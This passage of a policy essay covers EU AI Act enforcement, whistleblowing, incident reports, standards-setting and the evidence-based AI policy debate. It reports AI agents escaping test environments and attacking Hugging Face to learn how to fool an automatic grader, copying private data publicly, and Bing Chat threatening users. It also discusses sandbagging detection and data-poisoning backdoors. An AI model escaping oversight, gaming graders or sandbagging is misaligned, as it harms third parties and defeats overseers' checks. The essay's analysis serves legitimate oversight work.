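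The exemption itself gives some support for this, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear how this limit applies when a model leaves a supposedly sealed environment. The phrase most naturally describes a test that a company chooses to run in the real world, and neither company chose to do that.

On the wording alone, Scannell seems to have the better argument about a model that was never for sale, because a model can affect a market without being placed on it. A court may also hesitate to uphold a large fine based on an analogy with viruses. But the Act's purpose favours the Commission, since it would be strange if loss of control were one of the Code's four compulsory risks but fell outside the law when it happened.

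The Commission's best case may concern models other than the research model. OpenAI says that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, both of which it has sold. If any of these models was already on the EU market at the time, the company would find it much harder to rely on the exemption for activity before release. The Commission could then ask whether the company had assessed that model's risks properly and kept it secure. The exact dates of the incidents and the EU releases could therefore matter more than the larger debate about testing.

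If the Commission loses, the EU could amend the Act, and MLex reports that lawmakers are already discussing whether the Act needs to cover testing. Until then, a company that is unsure whether it must report can still do so. The burden would be small, but the company might fear that reporting would look like an admission that the Act applies.

### Complaints and whistleblowing

An employee can sometimes alert a regulator before the company does. Staff at OpenAI knew in May that models had reached the internet, and its leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the public did. Mätzler lists three channels the AI Office has opened: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model).

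Article 89 gives downstream providers a specific right to complain. They must describe the facts, name the rule they think the model's maker has broken and explain why. For example, a company whose booking software uses a model from Heron, the imaginary developer, might notice after an update that the model has started to run commands nobody requested. It could send the AI Office its logs from before and after the update. The company may see a fault before Heron does, but it depends on Heron for its product, so it may prefer to complain privately.

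The whistleblower tool is for people with inside knowledge, such as current or former employees. They can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials through an encrypted system. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. The directive bans retaliation such as dismissal or demotion, and in a dispute the employer must show it acted for another reason.

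The European directive protects whistleblowers most strongly if they work in the EU. Most staff at the leading American developers work elsewhere, and the directive probably wouldn't help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

California's SB 53 gives that engineer some protection, but it has two large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so somebody who finds a hidden message board while repairing internal software might not qualify. It also protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. This excludes the AI Office, which has the strongest powers to act on the information.

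An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Other state laws are broader in some ways. New York's general labour law, for instance, protects workers in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal or a substantial danger to public safety.

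No complaint or whistleblower is known to have revealed any of the summer's main incidents. This may only be because the channels are new, or because regulators are keeping their sources confidential.

### Reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can find problems that a company's own monitoring misses, as the wiki case showed. They usually follow responsible disclosure, which means telling the company privately, giving it time to fix the problem and then publishing. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws, normally publishes them after 45 days whether or not the company has a fix. The Code's rules for evaluators follow the same principle.

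Telling the company privately before publishing works well for a jailbreak, since early publication would help attackers, but it works less well for misbehaving agents. If thousands of agents are already using somebody else's website, the owner needs to know immediately, and a regulator may need to see the evidence before the company deletes it. A researcher should probably contact the company, the website's owner and the regulator on the same day, and leave out anything that would help someone repeat the attack. In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same state office that receives developers' reports.

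### What a useful report contains

State laws ask for little more than the date and a brief description, which would tell officials almost nothing about how worried to be. Arnold and Llerena propose a much longer set of questions. The most important ones for a regulator are:

- How difficult was it for the model to escape, and what instructions and incentives did it have?
- How did the model and its safeguards differ from what the public can use?
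- When did the incident begin, and when did the company detect it, stop it and tell the victims?
- Had there been earlier warnings?
- Is any harm continuing, and what will change before the tests resume?

The Code's reports are closer to this. They cover the chain of events, the cause, any safeguards that failed and related near misses. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

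OpenAI's 37-page public report answers many of the questions. It includes a detailed timeline, and in it OpenAI admits that earlier signals could have led to a faster response. But Forlini notes that the report omits the exact prompt, so outsiders can't tell how strongly OpenAI had pushed the models to succeed at any cost.

The independent review by METR and Redwood Research shows why a regulator should want the underlying records too. OpenAI first said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. The reviewers read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. This is a different problem for a regulator, because protecting the test answers better would not have solved it.

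Their review covered only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request. The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public still depends on OpenAI's account of them. An official with the power to demand information could ask about those months. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Publishing these records in full could expose victims' data and working attacks, but giving the AI Office confidential access would avoid most of that risk.

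A report should also say how many cases the company examined. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. That rate can mislead, because a model could only break into a real company if its test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. If 600 of the runs had that fault, the rate among them would be 1%. Anthropic's public account doesn't give the number of runs with the fault, so the AI Office could usefully ask for it.

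## How papers, public comments and technical standards enter the rules

A researcher with no official appointment and no incident to report can publish a paper, answer a call for comments or help write a technical standard. For the most advanced models, a paper has the clearest legal path because the EU Code requires companies to keep up with the state of the art. Comments take the least effort, but it is hard to tell whether anyone acted on them. A European standard can carry more legal weight than a paper or a comment, but the first one for the AI Act took more than three years.

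### How a paper can raise what the Code requires

Many measures in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* only have to be "appropriate", which can mean following best practice (the methods that developers accept among themselves). But Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be at least state of the art.

Companies therefore can't exclude an inconvenient test by not using it, and a university group could in principle raise the requirement without persuading any developer. However, the Code's recitals allow a company to use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

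Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model. One published way to detect it is to add random noise to the model's parameters. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, so a higher score suggests that the model was sandbagging. Suppose a university group improves this test and tries it on 40 small models, 20 of which the group trained to underperform. The test flags 17 of those 20 and one of the 20 ordinary models.

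Heron, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, is selling a newer model. The model solved 20% of the hacking challenges that define Heron's next risk tier, which starts at 35%. Under Measure 3.1, Heron must gather information that doesn't depend on its own model, for example through a literature review. Its staff find the paper, and Measure 3.2 requires them to take it into account when they design their tests. They run the new test, and the model's score rises to 45%.

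Heron justified selling the model by assuming that it could not reach the tier. A materially better evaluation method is one of the grounds on which Measure 7.6 can require an updated Model Report. Heron must reassess the risk, add any safeguards required for the tier and send the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving it.

The process could stall at several points:

- **Heron never finds the paper.** A literature review is only one of eight suggested ways to gather information, and the company decides how thorough to be.
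- **Heron denies that the test is state of the art.** It could reasonably object that the models were small and their sandbagging artificial. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could also be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.
- **Heron says its justification still holds.** It might argue that its safety margin already allowed for some underperformance, and so never run the test.
- **Heron takes its time.** The Code asks for an update within a "reasonable" period. Its most capable models need a new report every six months anyway, but Heron can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate.

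An official who has read the paper can use Measure 10.1 to press Heron to justify using an older test. The AI Office or the Scientific Panel could also publicise the finding, since companies are expected under Measure 2.1 to consider relevant information from both bodies when they identify risks. A researcher should therefore send the paper to both bodies instead of waiting for a developer to notice it.

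Publishing working code and results on larger models would also help. Heron would struggle to call a test impractical if an official could run it on an open model in an afternoon.

The text allows for a paper to prompt an update to a Model Report, but no company is publicly known to have made an update for that reason yet. The full reports are confidential, so it may have happened without becoming public.

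### How findings change on the way to officials

Papers also reach officials through think tanks, which usually have more contact with government than academics do. For example, in October 2025, AISI and others found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in a language model. Seven months later, *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, used this finding to support its case for stronger federal security standards. The institute is close to the Trump administration.

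They inferred that a skilled attacker could compromise one of today's most capable systems by tampering with a tiny fraction of its data. This may be true, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and in the main experiments the backdoor only made models write gibberish. An official who read only the brief would probably think the evidence was stronger than it is. Researchers can't stop others from overstating their results, but they can put the most important limits in the abstract, which is often the only part a busy reader sees.

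### How a call for comments works

In the United States, an agency usually publishes a notice with its questions and a deadline in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone can reply, and the agency normally posts the replies online. If the agency is making a binding rule, a 1946 law generally requires it to consider the comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important comment. An agency that is only asking for information or writing voluntary guidance has no such duty.

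NIST's January 2026 call on the security of AI agents was a request for information. It gave people 60 days and drew about 400 submissions, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). The presentation gives no breakdown of who sent them. The questions covered:

- security threats that are specific to agents, and how they may change;
- ways to make agents more secure during development and use;
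- whether existing cybersecurity methods work for agents;
- how to measure an agent's security and anticipate risks during development;
- how to limit and monitor an agent's access once it is in use.

Interpretability researchers could have useful answers to the last two questions, for instance on whether a probe can detect that an attacker has hijacked an agent. The last question became urgent four months after the deadline, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

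In late March, NIST still listed its guidelines on agent security as "upcoming", so nobody could yet compare the submissions with the finished guidelines. If the 400 submissions averaged ten pages, NIST's staff had 4,000 pages to read. A researcher with one good experiment should probably put it on the first page and say which question it answers.

Commenters can influence guidance more easily by responding to a draft than by answering an open question, because they can propose exact words and later check whether they appear. NIST was also taking comments until 31 March on draft guidelines for automated evaluations (AI 800-2). The guidelines cover the validity, transparency and reproducibility of tests, subjects that many academic researchers know better than most officials do.

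### Comparing submissions with the final text

The government asked for ideas for the White House's AI Action Plan in February 2025. It received more than 10,000 comments, many of them from individuals, and published the plan that July.

In its submission, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws and to protect companies' freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds, which is much weaker than overriding them, and did not address copyright. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test both American and foreign models for national security risks, and the plan assigned that job to CAISI.

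Anthropic's request closely matches the plan, but this is weak evidence that its comment had any effect. Others asked for similar things, the companies could talk to officials privately, and the administration may have wanted the testing anyway. Showing influence would require either an unusual proposal that later appeared in the plan or a statement from officials about which comments changed their minds.

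The EU's consultations work similarly. The Commission puts a questionnaire online, sometimes with a draft, and usually allows four to twelve weeks for replies. It often publishes a summary of the replies but doesn't have to answer each one.

In April 2025 the AI Office consulted for a month on guidelines about which models count as general-purpose. In its working text, it suggested a threshold of 10^22 training operations. The final guidelines, published in July, raised this to 10^23 and added a test of what the model can generate. By the usual estimate, a model with 3 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens uses 3.6 × 10^22 operations, which is above the proposed threshold but below the final one.

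This is better evidence that consultation matters, because the AI Office had published its initial position and then changed it. But it doesn't show whose argument persuaded the office, or whether its staff changed their minds on their own.

Other consultations take much longer to produce a text. The Commission asked for practical examples of high-risk AI systems between 6 June and 18 July 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025). The resulting guidelines were still a draft in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). By then, anyone who had submitted an example from a fast-moving field would have needed to check whether it was out of date.

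### How a standard gains legal force

Companies care about European standards because following one can protect them in a dispute. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 organisations, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the AI Act.

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC. For AI, their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. National standards bodies then collect comments in a "public enquiry" and vote. The committee deals with the comments, and a second, formal vote normally follows before publication.

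A published standard has no special legal status until the European Commission checks that it matches the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. For example, if a company follows a cited standard on data quality and a regulator still thinks its data breaks the law, the regulator has to prove it.

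The European Commission also says that only harmonised standards give this presumption. That contradicts CSET's description of the Code, so a signatory probably has less legal protection than CSET suggested. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard on the same duties comes out. None is close, because the standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, such as hiring software, not general-purpose models.

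ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works in a similar way internationally and typically takes about three years to produce a standard. NIST writes its own guidelines and also tries to speed up the work of standards bodies. In its "zero drafts" project, it prepares an early text with help from the public and then submits it to a standards body. By March 2026, NIST had released outlines for two zero drafts, one on testing AI and one on documenting datasets and models.

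| | Who writes the text | Who approves it | Legal effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CEN and CENELEC** | Experts who join through national bodies | National members | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites it |
| **ISO** | Experts who join through national bodies | National members | None, unless CEN or CENELEC adopts it and the Commission cites it |
| **NIST guidelines** | NIST staff, with public comments | NIST | None |

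CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full, which gives researchers outside Europe an indirect way to influence European rules. This didn't work for ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's existing standard for managing AI, because the Commission found that its goals and definitions didn't match the AI Act and asked for a new standard. For general-purpose models, signatories may be able to rely on international standards, including ISO's, that cover the provisions of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, under the terms of the Code.

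### Who can join, and what it costs

Experts join JTC 21 by applying to the standards body of a member country, such as DIN in Germany. They don't need to work for a company. The European consumer group ANEC helped with the first AI Act standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Commission officials attend meetings to check that drafts fit the law, but they don't write the drafts.

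The main burden on experts is time, since they may spend years in meetings. An AI company can treat this as part of an employee's job, but a university may not reward it. The EU's StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, or roughly €7,800 each. That would cover travel and some working time, but not several years of regular work.

Even reading the documents can be expensive. DIN (2026) charges from €149.80 for the draft of the first AI Act standard, though some national bodies let people read drafts free online during the comment period. Following a draft's progress has also been difficult for outsiders. According to the AI Standards Hub, this required insider access to committee meetings, or piecing together minutes and draft work programmes, until one expert built a free online tracker.

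The lack of openness led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman, the complainant had been questioning the Commission since December 2024 about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. On 27 November, the Ombudsman announced a request that the Commission make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request isn't binding, and it came nearly two years after the first questions, when much of the drafting was over.

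### The AI Act standards in late 2026

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. By mid-October 2026, it had cited one standard.

That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The vote closed on 11 June, and the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost three and a half years after the Commission's original request in May 2023.

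The quality management standard may protect companies less than they expect. In its request, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. A company that fully follows the standard could therefore still have to argue about which requirements it is presumed to meet.

The other standards are further behind. The draft on risk management went to public enquiry only in May 2026, according to CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development, but some of these, such as a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, don't give companies a way to show compliance.

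The delay is partly due to JTC 21's unusual size and its need to reach consensus. But Adam Leon Smith also points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas where no state of the art exists. A committee can write down what engineers already agree on much more easily than it can settle an open research question. If nobody knows how to measure a model's robustness, a good paper might help more than further meetings.

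In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN and CENELEC can also publish a draft without the formal vote if it passes the public enquiry. These changes are understandable, but they make it harder for newcomers to influence the standards, because newcomers can't easily join the small group and lose a later chance to object.

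Proposals for other AI standards have had to wait even longer. Since 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC have postponed registering proposals that aren't directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Work on these can't begin until the responsible group has dealt with the comments from the public enquiry. A proposed European standard for detecting sandbagging in general-purpose models, for example, would probably be postponed too.

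### The delay of the high-risk rules

Late standards have already changed the law. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation postponed them, giving the late standards as one of its reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
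|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legislators fixed these dates. The Commission had originally proposed tying them to the readiness of standards and other support tools, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Fixed dates seem better, because under the original plan a company with experts on JTC 21 could have postponed its own duties by slowing the committee down. But the duties will now apply in December 2027 even if the standards aren't finished, and companies would then have to work out for themselves what "robust" or "accurate" requires.

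The delay also has a lasting effect on which systems the rules cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company could sell hiring software in November 2027 and keep it outside these rules for years by not changing its design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

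The delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, so a company like Heron must still use state-of-the-art tests. It does give researchers interested in high-risk systems more time to contribute. The amending regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety law together. Those standards will need evidence on how AI fails inside machines and medical devices, which researchers can start collecting before the drafting begins.

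## How much evidence governments should require, and whose they hear

Legislators often have to decide on a rule before researchers have settled the question behind it. Some people think governments should regulate AI only after somebody has demonstrated harm and found a reliable way to measure it. Others reply that if governments wait, they may never get this evidence, because AI companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it.

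### The case for waiting

The dispute became prominent in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", often from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. These calls implied that legislators should wait until researchers knew more before regulating such risks.

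Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

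Similar arguments have been common in Washington. ICLE (2026), a law and economics research centre, praised the White House's March framework for "a focus on harms rather than speculative risks". In June, David Sacks said there was "very little evidence" for claims of an imminent AI catastrophe, though he was open to seeing some (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). About five weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but it showed that agents could escape a test and attack a real company.

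In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from a precise model of the game. Forecasters have neither for an AI catastrophe, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions can backfire. If only a few companies may build powerful models, a flaw in one model affects everyone who relies on it.

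### Why waiting may not produce the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that setting too high a standard for evidence makes it harder to get.

They begin with the existing evidence, which they consider biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Testers can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but may miss subtler bias in the words it associates with that group. And there is no record of a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the disaster on its tenth launch. Nine successes are consistent with a failure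 rate of up to 28%, by the calculation used earlier for 300 clean test runs.

A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect risks that are new, hard to measure or embarrassing to companies.

Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was too uncertain. To show how similar the language can be, they print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the sources. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047.

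Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules would produce better evidence.

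They propose 15 measures:

- a government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems;
- registration of advanced systems, including ones the developer doesn't plan to release;
- documentation of eight subjects: the system's intended uses and basic facts, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures;
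- access to these documents, in full for the authorities and with redactions for the public;
- a power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers;
- labels on AI-generated content;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- reports of substantial incidents.

In February 2025 they judged that the EU had nine of these measures fully and five partly, while the United States had only the institute. California has since adopted several, including incident reports and some protection for whistleblowers. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared had the court measure. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in a lawsuit. If every developer had to document its risks, the court measure would give companies less reason to follow that advice, because a court could see when one had documented them badly.

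### Answers to the argument

Companies may object that 15 measures are a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for the largest companies but not for small newcomers, which may be why California reserves its main duties for firms with large revenues. Companies may also fear that the documents will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues say this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

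The objection that process rules can restrict what companies do is harder to answer. If a developer needs an independent assessment before release and no evaluator is free for two months, the rule delays the release by two months. Under the EU Code, a company that finds its own model's risks unacceptable can't proceed.

Documentation rules may also produce many documents but little evidence, since a company that must report its test results can avoid reporting a bad one by not running the test. The AI Act's reporting duty did little to reveal the incidents of summer 2026, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce it when most of them happened. This suggests that reporting rules need inspectors, which makes them more expensive.

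The comparison with tobacco seems the weakest part of the argument. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause mass deaths. Casper and colleagues also chose industries in which the warnings proved right. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) mostly agrees with them but notes another difference, that some AI leaders publicise the dangers of their own technology. A cynic might say they do this to make regulators depend on them for advice. The tobacco case shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who demands it is insincere.

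The case for process rules is strong, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of it. They support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections because these would help whether or not their view of AI is right. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether governments should license powerful models or limit who can release them.

A lack of evidence can't justify those restrictions by itself. Supporters also need to argue that some harms would be too large or too permanent to risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal version of this argument, that international law could in theory require precautionary regulation of AI while the science is unsettled.

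### Who supplies the evidence

Developers can test their models however they like and read every log, but they also decide what to publish. METR and Redwood Research, for example, could correct OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack only because the company let them read the transcripts.

Evaluators paid by developers get some of this access, but they may also want to be hired again. According to Hiscott, studies in other industries have found that industry-funded research is more likely to reach conclusions that suit the industry. It's unclear how strongly this applies to AI evaluators, whose reputations also depend on finding problems.

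Academics usually have much less access, and many have ties to companies. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities that found 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. These figures are hard to interpret because a small grant from ten years ago counts as much as a current salary.

Disclosure would help readers judge such ties. Casper and colleagues complain that a prominent 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 academic authors had positions at companies that regulation might affect. The 17 later added a general note about unlisted affiliations, and have since published details of their company ties. They have also called on governments to make AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, so they weren't simply arguing for delay.

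Campaign groups rarely see a model's internals or a company's test records, but they can study public documents. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a Public Citizen report, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI issues in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for 18%.

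The count includes anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles even once, and many clients, such as Netflix and Walmart, don't develop advanced models. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, blames this lobbying for stopping federal rules. The count shows who can afford to lobby, but not whether their lobbying stopped the rules.

Spending on lobbying has risen too. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The whole technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in the EU, up 55% since 2021, according to an estimate by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that Space War reported.

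Companies don't all ask for the same thing. Anthropic, for example, supports mandatory testing. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, partly on AI safety standards, and more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. But a company that asks for regulation can also have a conflict of interest, because a large developer can afford compliance costs that might keep out a smaller competitor.

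*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the sources cited in public comments on federal AI proposals. In comments of the same length, businesses cited fewer sources than universities and civil society groups did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but businesses weren't clearly more likely to do so than others. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and civil society groups were the largest category among those 38. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed, so an agency can't rely on journals to have checked the research it receives.

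The number of sources in a comment is a poor guide to its influence. Businesses may not need citations in their comments if their lobbyists can talk to officials directly. Tran and colleagues also describe an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### What makes a finding usable

An official with little time needs to know which policy question a study helps answer. The claim that models are getting better at hacking raises several questions, such as whether to restrict a release and whether to warn hospitals to update their software, and evidence that helps answer one may be useless for another.

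The official also needs to know exactly what the researchers tested. A briefing on Kimi K3's simulated attack, for example, should name the model and the date, and explain that the practice network had no defenders. A later version, or the same model with better tools, could do much better.

Uncertainty should be in plain terms. "One success in ten, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%" is more useful than "preliminary results suggest". (For interpretability methods, an error rate may not exist yet, and the briefing should say so.)

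The briefing should name the decision that the finding could affect and the result that would overturn the finding. For instance, if a second team finds no effect on a newer version, the official should know whether to drop the conclusion or narrow it.

Governments can help by explaining which evidence they would use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of "marginal risk", the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. If officials had asked for that comparison, a researcher could have planned from the start to include a group with only a search engine.

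### A briefing note from a real abstract

The study by Tran and colleagues is a good example because its abstract is careful but easy to misread. It says the findings "complicate a narrative that public comments alone are means to information capture". Information capture is when companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. A note for an agency planning a call for comments could read:

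Businesses probably don't dominate the evidence in public comments on federal AI policy, judging by the sources cited. A study examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, excluding very short comments. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited a little over twice as many sources as individual businesses. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many. The university figure could reasonably be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.3 times. The study did not measure the quality of the sources or their effect on policy, and it did not cover private lobbying. We suggest asking businesses for the data behind their technical claims, though the study did not test whether this would improve the evidence. We would reconsider if businesses were already supplying useful data of their own, which a count of citations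 could miss.

The note has to keep the point of the word "alone", which it does with the sentence about private lobbying. Otherwise, an official could conclude that industry has little influence over AI policy, which the study doesn't show.

The note also reports that trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses, so industry may leave some of its formal arguments to its associations. The abstract omits this, so an official who read only the abstract might think that industry as a whole supplies little evidence.

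Details such as the statistical model and the accuracy of the software that extracted the citations can move to an annex. About a fifth of the items the software extracted didn't match what human readers had marked. This matters for the comparison mainly if the software made more mistakes with one group's comments than another's. For a study of an AI system, the model's version, tools and safeguards would have to stay in the main note.

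### When governments aren't interested

A clear note can't help if nobody in government wants to read it. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* points to the change from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to the Paris "AI Action Summit" in 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about safety. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents, News From The States still judged in *'Dumbfounds us all'* that Congress was unlikely to respond to the warnings before the midterms.

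Whittlestone suggests three ways to respond. Researchers can make better arguments for AI safety to officials or the public. They can develop policies that reduce risks while genuinely serving another goal, such as preparing for cyberattacks. Or they can prepare proposals for a time when governments are more interested.

The American testing institute's survival is some evidence for combining safety with other goals. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues thought the new administration might close the institute, but it survived under a new name, with more emphasis on national security and competition. Whittlestone warns against pretending that a safety policy serves another purpose, because researchers could lose trust they need later.

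The case for preparing in advance is stronger, because political interest can return quickly. In May, the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) complained that the White House had moved from a light-touch approach towards stricter regulation within a couple of months. The June executive order then gave agencies 60 days to design a testing process, which was too short for most new research but long enough to adapt an existing, tested proposal.

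The new Congress may provide another opening. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks that members want to regulate AI heavily but that the threat of a presidential veto could lead to a lighter compromise. People on both sides will probably bring draft bills.

Preparation also has risks. A proposal written for last year's models may fit the next crisis badly, and its supporters may be tempted to present any incident as proof that they were right. They could reduce both risks by stating in advance which finding would justify each measure. For example, a proposal could require government approval for a release only if two independent evaluators find that a model can complete a realistic attack on a defended network. People who disagree about how likely that is could still agree on what to do if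 it happens. When officials say they are open to evidence, as Sacks did, researchers could also ask them which result would change their minds.
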